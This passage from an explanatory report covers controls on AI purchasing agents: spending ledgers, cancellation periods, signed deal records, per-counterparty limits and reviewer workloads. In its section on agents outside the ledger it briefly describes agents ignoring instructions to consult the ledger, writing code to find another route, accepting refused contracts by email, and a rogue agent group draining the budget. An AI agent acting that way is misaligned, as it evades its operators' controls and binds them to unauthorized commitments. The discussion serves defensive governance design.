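Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of control over systems of agents. At the first, one organization governs every agent. At the second, several organizations agree on rules, as they do when they join a marketplace. At the third, agents deal with strangers on open networks, and nobody can set rules for everyone.

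A firm can run a ledger at the first level without anyone's permission. It can also make each agent recheck its authority immediately before signing, which the agent in the earlier server purchase failed to do. The gap between the check and the signature should be as short as possible because the limit could change in between, much as the available $50,000 disappeared between one agent's check and its reservation.

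Once the agent has signed, the firm usually needs the supplier's agreement to cancel. At the second level, a marketplace could give every buyer a cancellation period. For large commitments, Reid and colleagues recommend both a cancellation period and a written summary of the terms, which both agents would confirm before the deal becomes binding.

A cancellation period helps most with a sudden build-up. If fifty agents all ordered on Monday and the firm saw the total on Tuesday, a three-day period would let it cancel every order. If the firm discovered the slow build-up to $36 million, the same period would cover only the last three days of commitments, or $1.2 million. Suppliers might also charge more to offer a cancellation period, because a buyer could cancel whenever prices fell and order again at the lower price.

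Organizations at the second level could also keep a shared record of their deals. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organization sign its own entries and that the record show any later changes. A signature would stop a supplier from quietly changing its account of what it had promised, but it would not prove that a delivery took place.

Reid and colleagues want these records mainly for investigating failures, so someone would still have to add up each firm's commitments. Firms that did not want rivals to see their contracts could use cryptographic proofs, which can show, for example, that a buyer has enough money without revealing its bank balance. A similar proof might show that a buyer's total commitments were below a limit, but only if the total included every contract.

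On open networks, a firm can do little more than protect itself. Reid and colleagues advise it to trust no counterparty by default and to limit its exposure to each one. But one person may pose as many counterparties. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. A firm that allowed $10,000 of exposure per counterparty could owe $880,000 to one person with 88 identities. A limit on the firm's total exposure would still work, because it does not depend on knowing who the counterparties are.

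### Promises that are hard to price

Mohammadi's charging rule works poorly for rare losses. An indemnity of up to $50,000 with a 1% chance of a claim costs nothing 99% of the time, so its charge under the 95% rule would be zero. The firm's agents could sign 900 of these indemnities without using any of the limit.

If the ledger applied the same rule to all 900 indemnities together and the claims were independent, the charge would be about $700,000. Mohammadi mentions another measure, expected shortfall, which averages the worst outcomes. If it averaged the worst 5%, the charge would be $10,000 for each indemnity, or $9 million for all 900. That is 20 times the expected cost of $450,000, so it would be safe but could block a lot of ordinary business.

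No finite charge covers the worst case of an unlimited indemnity. The simplest control is to bar agents from accepting one without a person's approval, but this works only if the software recognizes the clause. Mohammadi's ledger applies the highest matching charge to any act it cannot identify. That would not help if the software correctly identified a maintenance contract but missed the indemnity in it.

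### Limits that block urgent purchases

The ledger in Mohammadi's simulation allowed all the routine orders before the rush but only 14% of the orders during it. Some of the refused orders may have been good decisions, since the agents were trying to buy before prices rose. If the firm needed $1 million of those goods and later paid 10% more for them, the ledger would have cost it $100,000.

The rush also used up the budget for later orders. Doubling the budget left more room but let exposure exceed the tolerance in up to a third of runs. Letting an approver authorize up to 50 extra orders per period worked better. This restored 93% of the business after the rush and added $75,000 of exposure, which the ledger recorded separately as approved. A firm that raises a limit for an emergency should also set a time for the limit to return to normal, as FINRA expects brokers to do.

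### Agents outside the ledger, and a ledger that stops

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes checks an agent chooses to make from checks it cannot avoid. Telling an agent to consult the ledger makes an unauthorized deal less likely, but the agent may ignore the instruction. The firm gets a stronger guarantee if only the ledger's software holds the passwords and signing keys needed to complete a purchase.

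Even that may not cover every deal. An agent that can write code might find another route, and an outside company that runs an agent may let the firm see the agent's logs but not block its actions. An employee may also use an agent the firm does not know about. If an agent accepts a contract by email after the ledger has refused it, the firm may still be bound through apparent authority, because the supplier does not know about the ledger.

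If every purchase must pass through one ledger, a failure in that ledger can stop all purchases. In Mohammadi's speed test, reserving and confirming a charge took about 2.6 millionths of a second, but the ledger ran on one computer and kept no permanent record. A firm with several offices would need their computers to agree before spending from the same limit. If the connection between them failed, the firm would have to stop buying or risk exceeding the limit. Giving each office a fixed part of the limit in advance could reduce the disruption, but one office might then run out while another had money to spare.

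A faulty agent could cause a similar stoppage by reserving most of the budget. In one test, a group of agents could do only 48% of its work because of a rogue group. Limiting the rogue group to 60% of the budget raised this to 89%.

### Approvers who stop reading

All these controls send some decisions to people. Reviewing each of the firm's 1,000 daily commitments for three minutes would take 50 hours a day. If the ledger flagged only 2% of them for review, it would take one hour. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with too much to read and too little time may approve commitments without properly checking them, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once.

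Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. For example, a firm could add a $500-a-month contract with an unlimited indemnity and see whether anyone refuses it.
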